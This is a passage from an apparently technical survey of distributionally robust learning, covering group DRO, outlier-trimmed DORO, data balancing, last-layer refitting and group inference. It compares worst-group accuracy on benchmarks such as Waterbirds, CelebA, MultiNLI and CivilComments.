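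Updating the radius during use worked better. Guo simulated a sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change partway through. With a radius calibrated once, before the change, the ball contained the truth 59.3% of the time. With a rule that kept adjusting the radius as misses occurred, the ball contained the truth 94.9% of the time, and coverage took 123 observations to recover after the change. The rule could adapt only because it received data from the new conditions.

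## 2018 to 2020: training for the worst group

Changing the radius of an ambiguity set does not help if the set contains the wrong distributions. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2018) proves that training a classifier over KL, chi-square and other divergence balls can produce the same classifier as ERM.

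### When reweighting examples changes nothing

When the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the worst-case distribution gives every error the same extra weight, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate $p$. For a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case error rate is $p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 40% when $p$ is 10% and 60% when $p$ is 20%.

Hu and colleagues prove that for any f-divergence, the worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 100%, and stays there. Below that ceiling, the two error rates rank classifiers identically. Suppose classifier A misclassifies everyone in a group that makes up 10% of the data and no one else, while classifier B misclassifies 11% of every group. A's worst-case error rate is 40% and B's is 42%, so A ranks as more robust even though it fails an entire group.

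Developers train with a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, under which some errors cost more than others. The conclusion survives if the model is flexible enough to represent any function and the data are unlimited. Take all the patients who share a certain medical record, 70% of whom are ill. The most accurate prediction is "ill". Suppose the robust classifier predicted "healthy" instead:

1. A robust classifier is the best one for its own worst-case distribution. So in that distribution, most patients with this record would have to be healthy, which requires a larger weight on the healthy patients than on the ill ones.
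2. But the classifier is right about the healthy patients and wrong about the ill ones, so its loss is higher on the ill.
3. Moving some weight from the healthy to the ill would therefore raise the average loss. It would also make the weights more even, which lowers the divergence.
4. The supposed worst case was not the worst, so the robust classifier must predict "ill", as ERM does.

For real models and finite samples, Hu and colleagues have a weaker result. In binary classification, any solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss. With a KL ball, for example, the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/a}$. The logistic loss is $\ell=\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the model's score for the right label, so if $a=1$ the weights are proportional to $1+e^{-m}$. Multiplying the gradient of the logistic loss by $1+e^{-m}$ gives the gradient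 of the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$. An example with a score of −5 then has a loss of 148 instead of 5. The steeper loss still favours the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, but it reacts far more strongly to outliers.

A simple model can still improve on rare cases this way, because it cannot fit every case and the loss determines which ones it fits. That may be why Duchi and Namkoong saw gains on their rare classes. But outliers can reverse the effect. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained models without group labels to predict whether defendants would reoffend. CVaR and chi-square training were unstable and did worse than ERM until the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples.

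### Putting known structure into the set

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to an ambiguity set that is too flexible because every example has its own weight. They instead sort the training data into categories and let only the proportions of the categories change, so all the examples in a category share one weight. The user must supply the categories, which might be class labels, finer subtypes such as types of flu, or the times and places of data collection.

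The chi-square worst case is then the ordinary error rate plus $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the error rates across categories. With the same radius as before, classifier A still has a worst-case error of 40%, because its error rates are 100% and 0%. Classifier B's error rates are equal, so its worst case is just its ordinary error rate of 11%, and B is now better under the robust criterion.

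Hu and colleagues compared the methods in 12 settings built from eight datasets, using linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5. Ordinary KL training had a higher average error than ERM in all 12 settings and a higher worst-case error over the categories in nine. The version with categories had the lowest worst-case error in 11 settings and practically tied with ERM in the other. On a letter-recognition task, it cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the average error from 14.3% to 19.3%. The test allowed exactly the shifts that this version had trained for, so its lead was to be expected, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

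### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, brought this idea to large neural networks. They presented the work in 2020, and their version, group DRO, became the standard one. The training data come from $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the ambiguity set contains every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{P}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}.$$

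The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses. No weighted average exceeds its largest term, and putting all the weight on the worst group attains that value, so the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

The ambiguity set has no radius, and the groups' sizes in the training data do not affect the objective. The set includes a population made up entirely of the rarest group, so it extends much further than a small divergence ball, but it has only $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

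Sagawa and colleagues define the groups to counter a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most training examples but not in general. If photographs of waterbirds usually have water in the background, a classifier can do well by looking at the background. The paper therefore uses one group for each combination of label and background. A classifier that relies on the background then has a high loss on waterbirds photographed on land, and that loss is the objective.

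The choice of ambiguity set made a large difference in a census-data test from *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), where the training and test samples had different mixes of education levels. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ERM, 3% with DRO that ignored the groups and 56% with group DRO.

### The training algorithm

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starting from equal weights, and alternates between updating these weights and updating the model:

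1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the average loss $L_g$ of each group in it.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the model to reduce $\sum_g q_gL_g$.

Suppose there are two groups with weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and a step size of 0.5 (large, to make the effect visible). The multipliers are $e^{0.1}=1.105$ and $e^{0.5}=1.649$, which turn the weights into 0.553 and 0.824. Dividing by their total, 1.377, gives weights of 0.40 and 0.60. The model's gradient step then counts the second group 1.5 times as much as the first. If the losses never changed, ten updates would raise the second group's weight to 0.98. Normally the extra weight lowers that group's loss, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

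Each weight is proportional to the exponential of the group's accumulated loss, so the rule resembles the KL worst case, applied to groups instead of examples. An earlier method trained on whichever group had the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the gradual update brings the worst-group loss to within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the optimum after $T$ steps. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

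### Three datasets with misleading patterns

The 2020 experiments used three datasets that later work adopted as standard benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues built the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds appear in a forest. In the test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and land backgrounds.

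CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. In the training set, 94% of the blond people are women, and a model that answered "not blond" for every man would be correct for about 98% of the men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" or "nobody" to create contradictions, so 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others.

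Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, list the number of training examples in each group:

| Dataset | Larger groups | Smallest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | Landbird on land 3,498; waterbird on water 1,057 | Landbird on water 184; waterbird on land 56 |
| CelebA (162,770) | Non-blond woman 71,629; non-blond man 66,874; blond woman 22,880 | Blond man 1,387 |
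| MultiNLI (206,175) | Without negation: follows 67,376, neither 66,630, contradiction 57,498. With negation: contradiction 11,158 | With negation: neither 1,992, follows 1,521 |

### Why large networks need regularization

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with ERM or group DRO, using ResNet-50 for images and the language model BERT for text. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

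| Training | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on the parameters | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
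| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. These networks have enough parameters to fit every training example (they are overparameterized). On CelebA, both methods classified practically every training image correctly, including those of blond men. When the loss is near zero in every group, the robust objective has almost nothing left to reduce. In the two-group example, losses of 0.001 and 0.005 would leave the weights at 0.4995 and 0.5005. The network's errors appear only on new images, because it had memorized the few blond men in the training set and still relied on gender elsewhere.

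Strong regularization prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which examples have high losses. Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty on the squared size of the parameters 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. With ERM, training accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was then 35.7%, because errors on its 56 images barely affect the average loss. With group DRO, it was 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of that improvement carried over to new images.

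Early stopping had a similar effect. Sagawa and colleagues trained for 1 pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds, 1 instead of 50 on CelebA, and 3 instead of 20 on MultiNLI. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, so regularization there had to come from early stopping.

In the linear models of the Wasserstein literature, DRO was equivalent to adding a penalty. Here DRO and regularization have separate effects, since regularization alone made ERM worse on the rare groups and group DRO alone changed little. Waterbirds is an exception, because group DRO led ERM by 17 points there even without extra regularization. Vanishing loss does not explain that lead, since both methods fitted all the training data. When Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 without early stopping, group DRO had no lead on Waterbirds (68.5% against 68.9% for ERM) but did on CelebA (66.3%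 against 44.0%). With early stopping, group DRO reached about 91% on both datasets.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, suggest that a larger network can do worse on small groups, even as its average accuracy improves, because training tends towards solutions that memorize fewer examples. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorize only the 240 training images whose background doesn't match the bird.

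### Correcting for group size

Regularization narrows the gap between training and test performance, but not equally for every group. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and only 1.0 point lower for the largest. A training loss of 0.1 on 56 images therefore predicts a higher test loss than the same training loss on 3,498 images. Sagawa and colleagues adjust for this by minimizing

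$$\max_g\Big\{L_g+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and the user tunes $C$. The square root comes from standard bounds on how far a training loss can fall below the true one, which shrink at that rate as the sample grows.

With $C=2$, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training then treats a loss of 0.10 on the small group as equivalent to 0.33 on the large group, and keeps reducing the small group's loss after the two losses are equal. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points. At $C=4$, the adjustment favoured the small groups at the expense of the large ones. The adjustment would have no effect under ERM, because it would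 add the same constant to every model's loss.

### Comparison with fixed weights

An obvious alternative is upweighting, which gives every group the same total weight throughout training. When the loss is convex, there is always a fixed set of group weights, the least favourable distribution, that gives the same model as DRO. Neural network losses are not convex, so such weights may not exist, just as no probability of rain made the covered stall the market trader's best choice.

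Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, and tuned the size adjustment for group DRO. The worst-group accuracies on test data were then:

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI it did worse than ERM, apparently because the rare groups received too much weight. These are the fairest of the 2020 figures, since ERM can do better than the regularized ERM models in the earlier table.

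The tuning used a lot of information about the rare groups. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a validation set drawn at random from the training data would have made the tuning harder and noisier.

### What the groups must get right

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time. Training over divergence balls, as Hashimoto and colleagues did with unlabelled users, needs no group labels but has the weaknesses that Hu and colleagues described. The labels for group DRO do not have to be exact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared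 with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

Leaving out a group that matters is riskier. If there are two groups and the user lists only the first, group DRO minimizes the first group's loss alone. ERM already minimizes the weighted average of the two losses, so any model with a lower loss on the first group must have a higher loss on the second. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for any number of groups. There is always at least one group for which, if the user omits it, either ERM already solves the incomplete problem or some solution of that problem is worse for the omitted group than ERM. This does not mean that every omitted group suffers.

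Group DRO also requires each group's distribution to be the same in use as in training, because its ambiguity set varies only the groups' proportions. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) used a version of CelebA in which the blond men wore no glasses in training but did in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%. Jo and colleagues then let each group's distribution vary within a small Wasserstein ball, measured on the network's internal representation of the images, with a larger radius for smaller groups. This raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1%.

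They also found that Waterbirds mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones, so some of the predictions counted as errors in the 2020 results may have been correct.

Comparing groups by their losses makes sense only if all of them can reach about the same loss. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, give the example of hospital patients who have had different tests. If the best possible loss is 0.50 for patients with few tests and 0.10 for patients with many, and the current losses are 0.52 and 0.40, group DRO concentrates on the patients with few tests, whose predictions can hardly improve. The paper's method subtracts an estimate of each group's best possible loss before taking the maximum. This leaves 0.02 and 0.30,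 so training concentrates on the patients with many tests. But the user has to estimate the best loss for every group, which is hardest for the small groups that the method is supposed to protect.

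## 2020 to 2026: Group DRO against simpler methods

Group DRO uses group labels, gives more weight to groups on which the model does poorly, needs strong regularization or early stopping, and is tuned on a validation set with plenty of rare examples. From 2021 on, researchers tested these ingredients separately to see which ones raise worst-group accuracy and whether a simpler procedure would do as well. Most used the 2020 benchmarks (Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI) and often added CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments. Toxic comments mention groups defined by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation more often than other comments do, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as toxic.

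### Outliers

Zhai and colleagues used CVaR and chi-square training, which need no group labels, to predict reoffending, and found both methods unstable and less accurate than ERM. They ruled out a failure of the optimizer because the robust loss fell steadily on training and test data while the accuracy fluctuated. They suspected outliers were the cause, since both methods put extra weight on the examples with the highest losses.

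To choose the 1,000 examples whose removal fixed both DRO methods, they ran five rounds of training a new model with ERM and deleting the 200 training examples with the highest losses. They then flipped a random 20% of the remaining labels. ERM got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became much less accurate and unstable again. This is good evidence that wrong labels can cause the failure, but weaker evidence that the 1,000 deleted examples were mislabelled, since the deletion rule would also remove correctly labelled people who are hard to predict.

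Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), discards a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each training batch, the examples with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. In symbols it minimizes

$$\min_{P'}\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P')\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell],$$

where $P'$ ranges over the distributions that remain after removing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. The ten losses, nine of 1 and one of 11, have a 20% CVaR of 6. With $\varepsilon=10\%$ the loss of 11 disappears and the CVaR is 1.

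Zhai and colleagues prove that if the losses have bounded variance, the trained model's CVaR on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. They also prove that no method using only the contaminated data can guarantee a better rate. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, for four overlapping groups in the reoffending data and 16 in each of the other datasets.

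| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

On CelebA, DRO without trimming was clearly better than ERM, though its average accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower. Trimming helped in all six comparisons, but by only half a point in one of them, and on the reoffending data the trimmed methods beat ERM by less than half a point. On CelebA, DORO also reduced the swings in worst-group accuracy between passes through the data, although they stayed larger than ERM's.

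Trimming works against the purpose of DRO when the rare group is as small as the share of errors. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, and Zhai and colleagues often set $\varepsilon$ to 1%, enough to discard that whole group if its members had the highest losses. In one experiment, worst-group accuracy on the test data was highest with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5%. Zhai and colleagues chose every final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Although the method trains without group labels, they were still necessary for tuning because none of the rules tried for choosing a model without them was satisfactory.

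### When weights make no difference

A 2022 paper from the DORO team gives a theoretical argument for why reweighting fails in large networks. In the earlier regression, both examples have input 1, and their outcomes are 1 and 3. With one coefficient, equal weights give a slope of 2, and tripling the weight on the second example raises it to 2.5. If we add a second input that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, coefficients of 1 and 2 fit both outcomes exactly, so they minimize the weighted loss for any positive weights.

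A model with more parameters than examples has many exact fits, and the question is which one training finds. For a linear model with squared loss, a gradient step with weights $q_i$ is

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Whatever weights are used, each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to $\theta$. Only one exact fit can be reached this way from a given starting point, because the difference between two such fits would be a linear combination of the inputs and also orthogonal to all of them, so it must be zero. ERM, fixed reweighting and Group DRO therefore end at the same model if they start from the same point and training continues until the model fits every example. The weights affect how fast training reaches that model.

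Classification needs a different argument because the logistic loss never reaches zero and the parameters grow without limit. As they grow, the decision boundary settles at the position farthest from the nearest training examples, and example weights that converge to positive values don't change that position.

The result assumes that the model is linear, or is a network so wide that it behaves like a linear one near its starting parameters. It also assumes that every example keeps a positive weight and that training continues until the model fits all the data. A small regularization penalty does not change the conclusion if the model still classifies nearly all its training data correctly. This agrees with the 2020 experiments on CelebA, where Group DRO beat ERM only once regularization kept the networks from fitting all the training data.

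Agnieszka Słowik and Léon Bottou studied the opposite situation, in which weights do matter, and asked when Group DRO gives the same model as ordinary training on a rebalanced dataset. At a model that minimizes the largest group loss, there are weights $q_g$, positive only for groups tied for worst, such that

$$\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta)=0 .$$

If the losses are convex, the model that minimizes the worst group loss also minimizes a weighted average of the group losses, so training with those fixed weights can replace DRO. If they are not convex, the weighted average is only guaranteed to be flat at that model. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1 and two groups have losses $\sqrt{\theta}$ and $\sqrt{1-\theta}$. The worst loss is lowest at $\theta=\tfrac12$, where both losses are 0.71. The equally weighted average is also flat there, but at its maximum, so training on balanced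 data would move $\theta$ away to 0 or 1, where one group's loss is 1.

Even in the convex case, the user does not know the right weights in advance. Equal weights are an easy guess, but the right weights are rarely equal, and finding them requires solving the DRO problem.

### Balancing the data

Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested that guess in 2021. They compared the leading worst-group methods with two ways of balancing classes or groups: reweighting the examples, and subsampling, which deletes examples at random until all groups are as small as the smallest. Subsampling groups removes more than 95% of the training data on each of the standard benchmarks, keeping 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA and 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs on MultiNLI. They nevertheless found that balancing was competitive with the leading methods, trained faster and added no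 settings to tune. They also concluded that group labels matter most for choosing among trained models, and much less for training.

The theory of reweighting suggests that deleting examples can work where weighting them does not because deletion changes what the network has to fit. In the full Waterbirds training set, a network that relies on the background has to memorize 240 exceptions, 5% of the images. In the subsampled set, it would have to memorize half of the images.

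Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, report a comparison that fits this explanation. They built a version of Waterbirds with 9,000 training images and skewed groups, on which ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 37.6%. Repeating images from the small groups until all groups were equal, which amounts to reweighting, gave 36.6%. Deleting images from the large groups gave about 78% or 84%. (The paper prints the average over groups as lower than the worst group, which is impossible, so the two figures are probably swapped.)

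They mainly find that a mix with equal groups is only one of many good ones. In their model, each example has two noisy features, one that always agrees with the label and one that agrees only some of the time. For any mix of groups, they calculate the best linear classifier and its accuracy on balanced test data. The balanced mix scores 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes they try score at least 91.8%. They also train neural networks on 343 mixes of each of four image and text datasets, and again many unbalanced mixes do about as well as the balanced one or better.

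Pan and colleagues calculate how to change the mix of examples to raise accuracy fastest, which helps a user who has to pay for rare examples. They tested the calculation on three starting mixes, chosen because it disagreed with simple balancing, and following it improved accuracy faster than balancing did. The calculation needs an estimate of how easily a network can separate each feature, and it becomes unwieldy with many groups.

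### Refitting the last layer

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed an even cheaper method in 2022, called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last. The frozen part turns each input into a list of numbers, its features.
3. Take labelled data that the network has not trained on, and subsample it until all groups are equal in size.
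4. Fit a logistic regression from the features to the label, and use it as the new last layer. Repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the coefficients.

Refitting takes under a minute once the features are stored, and only the held-out examples need group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) compare the published results in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. The refitted networks' worst-group accuracy was within 1.5 points of Group DRO's on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and 3 points lower on MultiNLI.

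The success of refitting implies that ordinary training had already learned features of the bird itself, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. Izmailov and colleagues used refitting to test whether Group DRO's advantage came from learning better features, in which case it should remain after both networks get a new last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for Group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no specialized training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ERM once the last layers were refitted. The researchers had tuned Group DRO's settings for worst-group accuracy and left ERM's untuned, so the comparison did not favour ERM.

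They conclude that Group DRO's gains come mostly from weighting existing features better. The choice of network and its pretraining data did change the features. ConvNeXt, a newer image network, reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA with plain ERM and a refitted last layer, the best published results until then. Strong regularization, which Group DRO had needed, had little effect on feature quality on most datasets.

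But the refitting trains on the validation images, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. Those images contain a larger share of the rarest Waterbirds group than the training images do. A version that refits on training data instead does worse. In the results Jo and colleagues list, it reaches 90.2% on Waterbirds, level with Group DRO, but only 80.7% on CelebA, where Group DRO reaches 89.3%.

In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) train a network's features with ERM on one part of the training data, then use Group DRO on another part to train only the last layer. They split the data because the features separate the rare groups better on images the network has not seen than on images it has memorized. A single layer has too little capacity to memorize the rare examples, so Group DRO no longer needs heavy regularization.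 In one Waterbirds experiment, they used 30% of the training data, with group labels, for the last layer. Group DRO on the whole network became unstable on validation data after about 100 passes, while their version did not. They report results competitive with Group DRO trained on all the group labels, using only a fraction of them.

In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) adjust a trained classifier's predictions without refitting it. They multiply the predicted probability of each class $i$ by $g_i/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the class's share of the data and $g_i$ is its share in a worst-case mix. In CelebA, about 15% of the people are blond. If the worst-case mix is half and half, the probability of "blond" is multiplied by 3.4 and that of "not blond" by 0.59, so a photograph with a 20% chance of showing a blond person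 is now classified as blond. The worst-case mix is chosen from a ball around a target mix, such as equal shares. With equal shares as the target, a radius of zero corresponds to average accuracy over the classes, and a very large radius corresponds to accuracy on the worst class. The user can change the radius without retraining the network.

The adjustment is the same for blond men and blond women unless the user knows the person's gender when making the prediction. Where the attribute is available, as with the type of camera that took a picture, the user can learn a separate adjustment for each value.

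### When rare examples are very few

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared Group DRO with last-layer refitting when data are scarce. For four of their five image datasets, they kept only 800 training and 200 validation images, including eight training and two validation images from each rare group. They trained one small network per dataset from scratch with ERM, then tried to correct it either by refitting the last layer on a balanced subset of the training images or by continuing to train all layers with Group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

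| Task (misleading feature) | Rare groups | Before correction | Last layer refitted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Two | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| | One | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling (opacity of a watermark) | Two | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| | One | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond hair (gender) | Two | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| | One | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | Two | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
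| | One | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles (size) | Original data | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO did better than refitting the last layer in seven of the nine settings, often by a wide margin. Delzer and Bender attribute refitting's weak results to vanishing loss, the same problem Group DRO had in 2020. The networks usually classified all 32 images in the refitting set correctly before refitting, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. Refitting did better on the follicle data, which had 93 refitting images per group, 81.6% of which the network classified correctly at the start.

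Delzer and Bender acknowledge that their study puts refitting at a disadvantage. The method's inventors recommend using held-out data, but Delzer and Bender held none back because that would have left even fewer rare images for the original network. The individual figures are also noisy. Each rare group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and the researchers used these figures to choose the final models. On the smiling task with two rare groups, Group DRO did better with labels from a clustering method, reaching 40.8%, than with the true group labels, even though only 20% and 58% of the images that the clustering assigned to the two rare groups belonged there. This suggests that chance decided some of the results.

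A third method did best overall. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, has a teacher judge whether the true class has also changed, and adds the images whose class has not changed to the training data. It had the highest average accuracy over the groups in six of the nine settings. In these experiments the teacher was another network, trained on balanced data, that stood in for a human expert, so this method had help that the other methods did not.

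These results suggest that with at least a few dozen held-out examples from each group, refitting one layer gives nearly all of Group DRO's benefit on image benchmarks, with a fraction of the computation and far fewer group labels. Group DRO still appears preferable when there are too few rare examples to set aside, and on MultiNLI, where it led the refitted network by 3 points and where upweighting had failed in 2020.

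### Inferring the groups

Training data often lacks group labels, so several methods use a first model's mistakes to guess which examples belong to rare groups. Just Train Twice trains the first model only briefly, so that it relies on the easy pattern, then trains a second model from scratch with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Correct-N-Contrast also uses a first model's predictions, but it trains the second model to represent two examples of the same class similarly even if the first model classified them differently.

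Qiu and colleagues combine the idea with refitting. They train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and leave it as it is. On the remaining 20%, each example gets a weight proportional to

$$\beta_y\,e^{-\gamma\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label and $\beta_y$ corrects for the size of the class. They then refit the last layer with these weights and a penalty that keeps it close to the old one. At $\gamma=4.4$, an example with $\hat p=0.1$ counts 34 times as much as one with $\hat p=0.9$ in the same class. The weights resemble those of the KL worst case, but because $\hat p$ lies between 0 and 1, no example can count more than 81 times as much as another in its class. A single mislabelled example with an enormous loss therefore cannot take over the objective.

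On Waterbirds, these weights gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total, close to balance. The table shows the worst-group accuracies (in percent) that Qiu and colleagues list, mostly from the original papers.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Just Train Twice | None | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
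| Correct-N-Contrast | None | 88.5 | 88.8 | – | 68.9 |
| Qiu and colleagues' method | None | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Refitted last layer | Held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | All data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Qiu and colleagues' refitting method added 6% to ERM's training time on average, compared with 205% for Just Train Twice and 550% for Correct-N-Contrast. All three still used validation data with group labels for tuning. On Waterbirds, the refitting method achieved nearly its full gain with about five labelled validation images, while balanced refitting on the same images did worse than ERM.

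The method is weakest on CelebA, where blond men are the worst group and blond women, the second-worst, are 14 times as numerous. It gives the same weight to a blond man and a blond woman whom the network finds equally hard to classify, so any weighting that gives blond men a fair share gives blond women far too much. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights possible from the predictions and class labels, and it could not balance the groups either. When the weights used true group labels, refitting on the same data reached 86% worst-group accuracy.

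Their chest X-ray test shows how much such a correction can reduce average accuracy. The task was to detect pneumonia in images from two sources, and the machine that took the picture gave misleading clues. ERM had an average accuracy of 95.3% but only 4.4% on the worst group. The inferred weights raised worst-group accuracy to 56.0% but lowered the average to 70.1%. Balanced refitting reached 59.8% on the worst group and 64.2% on average.

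In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) guess the groups from the network they are training. After a period of ERM, they measure how much closer each example's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. They split the data in half by this measure and continue training with a penalty for unequal losses in the two halves. Then they refit the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-balanced validation data, and keep the version that does best after refitting. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used group labels in the same way. The figures for earlier methods come from their original papers, so differences in training set-up may explain part of the lead.

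One of their controlled comparisons reproduces a finding of Izmailov and colleagues. Two variants, which split the data using different networks, had worst-group accuracies of 78.9% and 69.0% before refitting, and 90.3% and 90.6% after. Comparing training methods before refitting can therefore rank them in the wrong order, or show a large difference that almost disappears after refitting.

### Shifts inside a group

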